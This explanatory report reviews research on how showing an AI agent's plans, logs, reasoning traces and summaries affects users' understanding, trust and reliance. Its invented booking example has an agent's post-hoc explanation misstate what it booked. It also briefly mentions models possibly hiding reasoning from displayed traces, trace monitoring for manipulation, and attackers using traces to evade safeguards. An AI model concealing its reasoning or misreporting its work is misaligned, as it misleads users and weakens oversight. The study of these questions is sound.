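# How showing an AI agent's plans and reasoning affects users' understanding and trust

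## What do AI agents show their users, and why?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms, editing files or sending messages. After each result, it selects the next action. Chat assistants do less of this, but both now show some account of the work that led to the answer or finished task. The account may be a list of intended steps, a short reason for each step, a record of actions, or text that the model wrote before it gave its answer. In this report, a display is anything an AI system shows about its work besides the result.

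A display matters because users usually have to judge an agent's work without redoing it. They would gain little from delegating a task if they could check every part as quickly as the agent did it. They use the display to decide whether to accept the result, ask for a correction or take over. It may help them find a mistake, or only make a wrong result look carefully considered. A growing number of experiments try to distinguish these two effects.

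### One task, six displays

Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an agent to book a trip to a two-day conference in Vienna. She wants a flight that arrives on Monday evening and two nights in a hotel within walking distance of the venue, for at most €150 a night, with free cancellation. A few minutes later, the agent reports a flight and a hotel 600 metres from the venue at €138 a night. These details are true, but the agent has made a mistake, because the €138 rate is non-refundable and the refundable room costs €161.

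| Display | When the text appears | What the user might read |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: the steps the agent says it will take | Before it acts | "1. Find flights arriving Monday evening. 2. Find hotels near the venue, up to €150, free cancellation. 3. Book the cheapest pair." |
| Step rationale: a short reason for one action | With the action | "Opening this hotel because it is the cheapest within walking distance." |
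| Action log: a list of what the agent did | During or after the work | "Set filter: free cancellation. Sorted by price. Opened hotel page. Selected Saver rate, €138. Paid." |
| Reasoning trace: the full intermediate text | Before the answer, and between actions | "Flexible rate is €161, over the limit. Saver is €138. Can she cancel Saver? The filter was on, so probably. But the filter may cover the hotel and not the rate. Budget is a hard limit, go with Saver." |
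| Reasoning summary: a shortened trace | Soon after the trace | "Comparing hotels near the venue and choosing one within budget." |
| Post-hoc explanation: a justification of a fixed answer | After the booking | "This hotel is close to the venue, under your limit, and offers free cancellation." |

The plan was sound, but the agent departed from it. The step rationale is true but concerns distance and price, where nothing went wrong. The log shows the mistake, but only to a reader who knows that saver rates usually exclude cancellation. Only the trace states the agent's doubt, and in a real run that passage might sit among several pages about flights and check-in times. The summary omits the doubt. The post-hoc explanation is the most misleading of the six, because the hotel does offer free cancellation, only not at the rate the agent paid. A different mistake would change the ranking. If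 the agent had clicked the wrong date by accident, the log would show the date, and the trace might contain no sign of the error.

The categories are less tidy in real products. An action log often shows only part of the agent's trajectory, which is the full ordered record of its messages, actions, tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a hotel's booking system) and their results. Products can also show the same reasoning in several forms. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace, the text the model generates before its answer, from how an interface organizes and presents it. One trace could appear as running text or as numbered subproblems, and people might find errors more easily in one form than in the other.

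### Where the reasoning trace comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. A reasoning model writes out its working before the answer, while a model that must answer at once has nowhere to write down an intermediate result. The answer depends on the written working, so a subtotal or a rejected option can affect everything after it. For example, once the booking agent has written that €161 is over the limit, it can use that comparison in the next line. Agents can repeat this during a task. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes how the model can write new reasoning after each tool result, before it decides on the next call.

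Developers train models to write a reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, attributes its performance to reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the kind of text that led to high scores more likely. OpenAI reported that this training taught o1 to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy also rose steadily as it spent more computation on reasoning before answering, which suggests that the trace itself helps. The gap between the two models is weaker evidence of this, because they differ in more than their traces.

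A reasoning trace is useful because it improves the model's answer, even if nobody reads it. The same is true of older methods that prompted models for intermediate steps. Lim and colleagues list 25 reasoning methods with the criteria that earlier research applied to them, and task accuracy is a criterion for nearly all of them. People started to treat the output as an explanation only later. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) says that the company did not apply the training that gives Claude its usual manner to the trace, because it wanted the model to be free to write whatever helped it reach an answer. Users who open a trace are therefore reading something closer to rough notes than to a report, and Anthropic warned that they would find incorrect and half-baked passages.

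Displayed reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the system's output. Suppose the booking agent picked its hotel because it was listed first in the search results, but the trace mentions only distance and price. The trace is unfaithful even if everything it says about distance and price is correct. Conversely, the muddled passage about the cancellation filter could be a faithful record of a bad decision. Faithfulness therefore differs from correctness, and also from what Anthropic calls legibility, which is whether a reader can understand the text. A reasoning summary may misrepresent the trace, and the trace may itself misrepresent the process. Anthropic acknowledged the second problem in 2025, saying that its models very often base decisions on factors their traces leave out.

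### What developers show in late 2026

Whether someone can read a model's full reasoning trace depends mainly on whether the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, or hosted on a company's own servers. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model generates the trace on their own machine and can read all of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore used the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* so that they could show participants real traces. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also output their full traces. But whoever runs an open-weight model can still hide the trace from the people who use their product. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who build chat products on these models to show end users a summary instead of the trace.

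For hosted models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return a summary of the model's reasoning or nothing. Their documentation describes what developers receive through the API, and developers then decide what their applications show users.

- Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace. A different model from the one doing the task writes the summary. On the newer Claude models even the summary is off until the developer asks for it, and a request that tries to make the model write out its internal reasoning in the answer may meet a refusal.
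- OpenAI likewise withholds the raw text and supplies summaries only on request. In its own example the question is the capital of France. The answer is one short sentence, while the summary runs to a paragraph, in which the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm and settles on being brief.
- Google returns summaries on request as well, and can stream them piece by piece while the model works, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. The arrangement is the same in Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese page that covers the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash.

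All three companies charge developers for the whole reasoning trace, no matter how little of it they show. They also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which only the company's systems can read. The developer's program stores it and sends it back so that the model can continue from where it left off.

Besides summaries, agents can also show users notes on their work as they go. Several recent Claude models can write a "progress update" before a tool call, which Anthropic defines as a note on what the model has just found and is about to do, "written for the person watching the agent". In the trip example, this is the step rationale. In Anthropic's own example, a programming agent reports that it has confirmed that a piece of code never renews an expired login token, and that it is now editing the file to fix this. OpenAI has a similar category, called commentary, for messages such as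 a sentence before a tool call. Unlike a trace, these notes are meant to be read. However, a Claude model can skip any of them, and Anthropic notes that its models write fewer in long chains of tool calls, where a person watching probably has the most to keep track of.

Users cannot always tell which kind of text they are seeing. Palod and colleagues point out that the gpt-oss models' commentary is distinct from their reasoning tokens, and suggest that it might be an explanation written after the model had already reached its answer.

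### The reasons developers give

Anthropic made the fullest case for openness in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw trace visible. It argued that seeing how the model works makes answers easier to understand and check, and that the trace helps safety research because contradictions between it and the answer can expose deception. It also said that the traces were interesting to watch. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that attackers could study the trace to find ways around the model's safeguards. Much more speculatively, it added that a model that learned in training that its reasoning would be displayed might come to hide parts of it. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and promised to weigh the question again for later models. Its current documentation describes only summaries and gives "preventing misuse" as the reason.

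OpenAI, by contrast, chose from the start to hide the trace from users. Its main argument was that monitoring the trace, for example for signs that a model is manipulating the user, works only if the model writes freely. The company wanted to do this monitoring, so it held that it could not train the trace to follow its content policies or please readers. Without that training, the trace may contain things the company does not want users to see.

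OpenAI said it also considered user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on its reasoning. As someone who builds on such models, he objected to hiding the trace. OpenAI's current documentation mentions distillation, the training of one model on another's output, to explain other choices, such as why the system discards stored reasoning when a developer switches to a different family of models. It does not mention distillation to explain why the trace is hidden. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the trace has disadvantages, and said it tries to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

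The stated concerns for gpt-oss are more practical, namely that the trace may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the product's developer gave the model in confidence. In OpenAI's own products, a summarizing model screens out harmful content. Google gives no reason for withholding the raw text, but it recommends reading the summaries when an answer is unexpected, to see how the model broke down the task and to correct it.

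Most of these reasons concern safety, competition or speed (the answer can start sooner without the summary). Where the companies make a claim about readers, as Anthropic did about checking answers and Google does about correcting them, they present it as common sense and report no experiment on users. The claim may well be right, but it groups together several things that a display could change separately.

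### Understanding, trust and reliance

Understanding means the user knows what the agent did, whether it was right, and what it will do next. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting, following or not checking what the system produced.

Understanding, trust and reliance can move in different directions. Suppose the traveller reads the action log, notices the saver rate and asks the agent to change the booking. She understands more than before and has chosen not to rely on this result. Her trust could fall because the agent made a mistake, or rise because the log let her catch it. A second user skims a long trace, is impressed by how many hotels it lists, rates the agent six out of seven and keeps the booking. His trust and reliance have risen, but he still doesn't know that he cannot cancel. A third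 user gives the agent a low rating but keeps the booking because he has a meeting in five minutes.

More reliance is neither good nor bad in itself. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, while appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A display that makes people accept everything more readily will look helpful in a test where the agent is nearly always right and harmful in one where it often fails, but in both cases people have learned nothing about which results to accept. For a similar reason, Lim and colleagues measure separately whether people understand how a piece of reasoning fits together, whether they can find an error in it, and whether their trust matches the evidence in front of them.

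### Two older lines of research

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, faced this problem long before language models, when they studied operators who supervised automated vehicles and control systems. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an influential scheme for what an agent should show such an operator. The first level gives the agent's goals, status and current actions. The second adds its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under, and the third adds the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are. The scheme is based on what a supervisor needs to know, whereas the reasoning trace started as an aid to the model. In the trip example, all six displays in the table cover steps or reasons, but none includes the third level's projected outcomes, such as a warning that cancelling would cost the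 traveller €276.

The second line is explainable AI, which developed around systems that did one narrow job, such as classifying images. Its explanations were often heat maps over a picture or scores for how much each input had counted. According to Palod and colleagues, the field took these systems to be reliable but opaque, and aimed to increase users' trust by putting the systems' decisions into terms they could understand. That aim makes sense only if the system is usually right. Palod and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found explanations made people agree more with the AI's recommendations, whether or not those recommendations were correct. Palod and colleagues treat this finding as a warning for language models, but note that the earlier explanations were structured objects like heat maps, while a language model's explanation is fluent prose that need not match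 how the model arrived at its answer.

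## How do researchers tell whether a display helped?

In the usual experiment, researchers give people a series of outputs from an AI system, some right and some wrong, and ask them to accept, reject or correct each one. An output may be an answer, a recommendation, or an action such as booking a hotel room. Some participants see only the output, while others also see a display. The researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can check whether the people with the display accepted the right ones.

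In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees one version of the display. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, divided 559 people among an assistant that showed only its answer, one that added a reasoning summary and one that showed the full trace. People differ in ability and caution, so this design needs many participants to distinguish the display's effect from differences between the groups. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant uses several displays, and researchers compare each person's results across displays. This takes fewer people, but habits from one display can carry over to the next, so researchers vary the order. They also use different problems for each display, because participants who have already judged an answer can't judge it afresh.

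### What to count

Most measures of reliance start from two proportions:

- H = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs
- F = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

F measures overreliance. A perfect user has H = 1 and F = 0, while someone who accepts everything has H = F = 1. The same counts give two more measures:

- Accuracy = (correct outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs
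- Share of accepted outputs that are wrong = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance and found that 16 used accuracy. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user can score 70% by accepting everything from an AI that is right 70% of the time. Another measure is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", but a user can lower it by accepting almost nothing.

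Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way round this. Suppose each output leaves the user with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct outputs tend to leave better impressions than wrong ones, though the two overlap, and the user accepts whatever falls above some threshold. A display might pull the two sets of impressions further apart, or it might only lower the threshold. Two formulas separate these effects:

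- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d' is 0 when people accept wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and it grows as they get better at telling the two apart. c is positive when people lean towards rejecting outputs and negative when they lean towards accepting them. Both formulas rely on the approximation that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width.

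The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, which is a problem in practice because a participant who judges only a few outputs can easily accept all or none of them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Someone who accepted none of four wrong answers then gets F = 0.5/5 = 0.1.

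### Two displays with the same accuracy

Here is an invented example. An assistant gives 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong. One group of users sees only the answers, another sees them with display A and a third sees them with display B. These are the results for a typical member of each group:

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
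| Wrong answers accepted | 3 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| F | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 69% | 69% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 17% | 31% | 12% |
| d' | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| c | 1.04 | −0.03 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is the same with both displays, but they affect people's decisions differently. People with display A accept 20 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones than people with no display. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, measured by d', hardly changes. They are more willing to accept answers, and nearly a third of the answers they accept are wrong. People with display B accept seven more correct answers and no more wrong ones, so they have become better at telling the two apart.

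Display A raises accuracy because the group without a display was far too cautious, rejecting 35 correct answers. Almost anything that led them to accept more answers would have raised accuracy. That can be useful, but telling users that the assistant is better than they think might have the same effect, and neither approach would help a user decide which answers to accept.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result similar to display A's. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment on hard science problems, two displays also had equal accuracy but different patterns of acceptance.

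*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's payoffs with those of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It splits the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and a loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

### When the user answers first

H and F cannot show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because a user who accepts a correct answer may have known it already. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues proposed in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) that participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward.

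The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. The other four give two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice
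- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Both would be 1 for a perfect user. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues' later paper, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), adds an ethical reason for recording the first answer, because it matters whether the AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

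*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these measures with ten pooled datasets, many of them from older, narrower systems that did things like flag skin lesions. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time (RAIR = 0.34). When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time (RSR = 0.80). The RSR was high largely because people mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI advised. Treating 0.34 as H and 0.20, the rate of switching to wrong advice, as F gives a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means poor discrimination and a strong lean towards rejecting advice.

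A display can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's advice, but lower RSR than no explanation. An overall accuracy score could hide both effects.

Asking people for a first answer has become standard, and 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review did so. But Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may stick to whatever they said first. Asking first may also make people think harder. In an earlier study by Green and Chen, people decided best when they had to commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. The first objection is especially strong for agents, because someone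 who asks an agent to book a trip usually has no hotel in mind and so has no first answer to record. H and F are more natural measures in such cases.

### Confidence

Many experiments also ask participants how sure they are of each judgement. Fernandes and colleagues used a 100-step slider running from "unsure" to "certain". If researchers treat the rating as a probability between 0 and 1, they can calculate:

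- Confidence minus accuracy = average confidence − share of judgements that are right
- Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one

Average confidence minus accuracy measures overall overconfidence. A participant with display A who always reports 80% confidence and is right 69% of the time is overconfident by 11 points. But this measure doesn't show whether participants are more confident when they are right. Suppose two participants are each right 69% of the time. One reports 69% confidence on every judgement, and the other reports 75% on her right judgements and 56% on her wrong ones. Both average about 69% confidence, so neither is overconfident overall, but only the second participant's confidence helps identify which judgements to double-check. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference. It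 is about 0.21 for the first participant and 0.14 for the second.

Fernandes and colleagues use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well people's confidence distinguishes their right judgements from their wrong ones. It differs from d', which measures how well people distinguish the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, so a user can be bad at spotting the AI's mistakes and still know when she is guessing.

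### Testing understanding directly

A user can accept the right outputs without knowing what the agent did, so some experiments test that knowledge directly. A common task is to find an error. Lim and colleagues asked participants to identify the flawed step and then choose the type of error from five options. Only two types, a wrong calculation and a false premise, occurred in the material. The other three helped the researchers distinguish people who had found the error from people who only felt that something was off. Such experiments also need traces without errors, because someone who suspects everything will catch every mistake but also raise many false alarms.

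Researchers may instead ask participants which step mattered most. Lim and colleagues had them identify the key step, the point where the reasoning changed direction, and the earlier steps that supported a later one. This shows whether people can follow the text. Testing faithfulness, meaning whether the model's answer depended on the step they chose, requires an experiment on the model.

In a third kind of task, participants predict what the system will do. They might read the booking agent's plan and guess whether it will pay for the refundable room. Researchers check the guesses against what the agent did, then compare their accuracy with that of guesses by people who saw no plan, since some behaviour is easy to predict without one.

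### Why ratings and prediction tasks can mislead

Asking people whether they trust a display, or having them predict the AI's output, is much easier than watching them use the display for a real job. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these shortcuts give the same results as watching real work.

The participants looked at photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments with either four photographs of plates it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who saw explanations got one kind for half the session and the other kind for the rest.

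In one online experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about meals, as a proxy for the real task of judging the meals. In another, 102 people did the real task. Of these, 65 got the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 got only the recommendations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
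| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging meals: trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the photographs, but people who did the real task of judging meals preferred the ingredient list, even though they missed more of the AI's mistakes with it. A designer who relied on their ratings would therefore have picked the worse display for catching errors. Prediction scores would not have revealed the problem, because they showed no difference between the displays.

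Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can judge a meal by accepting the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. The researchers suspect that people found the ingredient list tiring to check, and may have thought the AI more competent because its explanation took more thought. They did not test this directly. In a third study, 11 people talked aloud while judging meals, and 8 preferred the photographs, like the people in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made them study the explanations more closely, though this small group, mostly graduate students, might have differed for other reasons.

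The differences in trust were small and the AI was simulated, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The ratings were of some use in judging whether explanations helped at all. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations, and they also judged more meals correctly (74% against 68%). The ratings failed as a way to choose between the two kinds of explanation.

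A newer result also suggests that users' ratings of their own reliance partly reflect their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI tended to follow its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). But the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

A user may need to predict what an agent will do before leaving it to work alone, so prediction can be part of real use. But study participants who know they have to make a prediction will probably read a plan more carefully than a user who wants to get on with something else.

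### Design choices that shape the result

A display's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of wrong outputs. Suppose the three groups in the invented example keep the same H and F, but 80 of the 100 answers are correct. Display A now raises accuracy from 43% to 70%, while display B raises it only to 54%. If just 20 answers are correct, display A lowers accuracy from 81% to 68%, and display B raises it to 84%. Each group's sensitivity stays the same whatever the proportion.

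Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong so that participants could not do well by accepting everything. But few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time, and people adapt to the system they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. H and F may therefore change when a display moves from a test with many errors to a reliable product.

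Results also depend on whether participants can check the answer themselves. If they can, they may ignore the display, and researchers learn little about its effect. Palod and colleagues therefore chose engineering entrance-exam problems and recruited high-school graduates, who knew the basics but generally could not solve the problems. This isolates the effect of the text, but outside the experiment a traveller can open the hotel's website, and a programmer can run the code. A good display might mainly help such users by showing them what to check, and an experiment that rules out checking cannot measure that benefit. Expertise also matters because it affects whether people can check an answer, and 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review tested lay people or crowd workers.

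Some experiments make people read the display, while most products let them ignore it. In Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace version, participants saw the trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. ChatGPT usually puts its reasoning in a drop-down section that users can leave closed, but Fernandes and colleagues left that version out because it would have added another factor to the design. Researchers can use forced reading to measure how a trace affects people who have it in front of them, and optional reading to measure the effect of offering one in a product, which may be very small if few people open it. They cannot isolate the trace's effect by comparing people who opened it with people who didn't, because those who open it may be more careful, or already suspicious.

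Researchers can use errors the AI makes on its own or plant errors themselves. Lim and colleagues planted theirs because a model's natural errors are hard to match across formats. They put exactly one error into each altered trace and checked it by hand, so they knew where it was. With natural errors, there may be no single wrong step for the participant to find, because a model may carry an early misreading through ten sensible-looking steps. Palod and colleagues used answers that models had got wrong on their own, as did Fernandes and colleagues in their experiment with law-school admission questions. This gives a more realistic test of acceptance but a less exact test of finding errors.

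Finally, payment affects how hard people try. Palod and colleagues paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave participants a reason not to click through. Buçinca and colleagues paid a flat fee. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when a mistake would have worse consequences, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss. A bonus for accuracy also penalises wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, though they are rarely equally bad. If the traveller in Lisbon wrongly accepts the non-refundable room, she stands to lose €276, while wrongly rejecting a good booking would waste a few minutes.

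## Do reasoning traces help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

Few experiments have compared people who see a reasoning trace with people who see only the answer. Two appeared in May 2026, and both teams concluded that traces make users more accepting or more trusting without improving their judgement. The data from one support a more favourable view of traces than the researchers took. In the other, people who saw full traces did worse, but the design makes it hard to say why. Some experiments on written explanations, which are shorter and tidier than traces, found benefits.

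### Exam problems that participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. They drew the other four at random from a larger set, so that the results would not depend entirely on a few hand-picked problems.

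One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. Four more groups of about the same size each saw one of these displays as well:

- the full trace that R1 wrote before answering
- a summary of that trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct, even if it was wrong
- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

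| Display | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
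| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The values of d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias) come from applying the formulas in the previous section to the paper's acceptance rates. The paper does not report these values.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because people who see them accept more answers regardless of whether the answers are right. Their table does not show this for traces. People with a trace accepted far more of the correct answers than people without one, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong answers. The same formulas predict that people with a trace would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers if it had only lowered their threshold for accepting an answer, but they accepted 54%.

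The trace group did have a lower threshold, as the change in c shows, but d' also rose from 0.16 to 0.57. If users had to pick the correct answer from a pair with one right and one wrong, a d' of 0.16 would mean picking correctly about 54% of the time, and a d' of 0.57 about 66%. The two-sided explanation gives nearly the same figure as the trace.

The paper's description fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since people who saw it accepted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones, though acceptance of correct answers rose much more. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanation helped people both accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary group did both too, by a smaller margin. All four displays reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

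People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw the trace than when they saw the two-sided explanation. The trace therefore suits tasks where rejecting a right answer is the worse mistake, while the two-sided explanation suits tasks where accepting a wrong one is worse, such as booking the traveller's non-refundable room.

### How much 25 people per group can show

Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the uncertainty is large. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each rate, are:

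| | Answer only | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 50.4% to 69.6% | 65.7% to 82.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 44.2% to 63.8% | 44.3% to 63.4% |

A rough calculation from these counts puts d' between −0.2 and 0.5 for people who saw only the answer, and between 0.2 and 0.9 for people who saw the trace. The difference is about 0.4, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every judgement as independent although each person made eight of them. The experiment therefore establishes neither that traces improved people's judgement nor the stronger claim by Palod and colleagues that traces were uninformative.

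Their more detailed statistical analysis accounts for differences between people and between problems, but it doesn't show how the trace compares with the answer alone either, because it tests each group only against the two-sided group. Accuracy with the trace was indistinguishable from accuracy with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.93, meaning that chance alone would very often produce a difference this large). People given the one-sided explanation accepted significantly more wrong answers than those given the two-sided one (p = 0.017).

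In the same analysis, the two-sided group was more accurate than the answer-only group (p = 0.032). But in a simpler comparison in the paper, the advantage was 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero, so the evidence for the two-sided explanation is also fragile.

One problem asked for the value of an integral, and the AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The favourable half of the two-sided explanation went through the derivation. The critical half listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as a wrong sign in an intermediate step, which would have led to a different option on the list. A careful reader might notice that the critical half described only possible mistakes, while the favourable half contained a derivation. The experiment doesn't show whether participants used the text in this way or whether reading any criticism simply made them more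 cautious.

### Familiarity with the problem

Before participants saw anything from the AI, they said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Their accuracy in judging the AI's answers differed considerably between these groups:

| Familiarity | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
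| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

When people who could not solve the problem saw only the answer, they were slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did best with the trace, and fewer of the answers they accepted were wrong (43.9%, against 45.9% with the two-sided explanation and 54.3% with the answer alone). The trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both measures, although Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for these users. People who thought they might solve the problem with time did best on both measures with the two-sided explanation.

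The pattern reverses among people who said they knew the answer. They judged most accurately with no display, and those who saw a trace were about 16 points less accurate. Some may have abandoned a correct answer after reading a long argument for a wrong one. However, this group must have made few judgements, because Palod and colleagues recruited people who generally could not solve such problems. Unlike the other participants, this group also had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they had something to compare it with.

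### Law-school questions that participants could often solve

Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with problems that ordinary adults have some chance of solving. Their 559 participants answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One question quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements most closely resembled it. Each question had an AI chat window beside it, and participants had to send the AI at least one message per question, with no upper limit.

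The AI answered five of the ten questions correctly, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored five. Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would score higher with either kind of reasoning display than with the answer alone, and that the summary would give people the most accurate idea of how well they had done.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
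|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

Neither prediction held. People who saw the full trace scored lower than the other two groups, and those who saw the summary scored about the same as those who saw only the answer. Trust was higher with either the trace or the summary than with the answer alone.

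Participants in all three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly. The trace group overestimated its performance more because its actual scores were lower.

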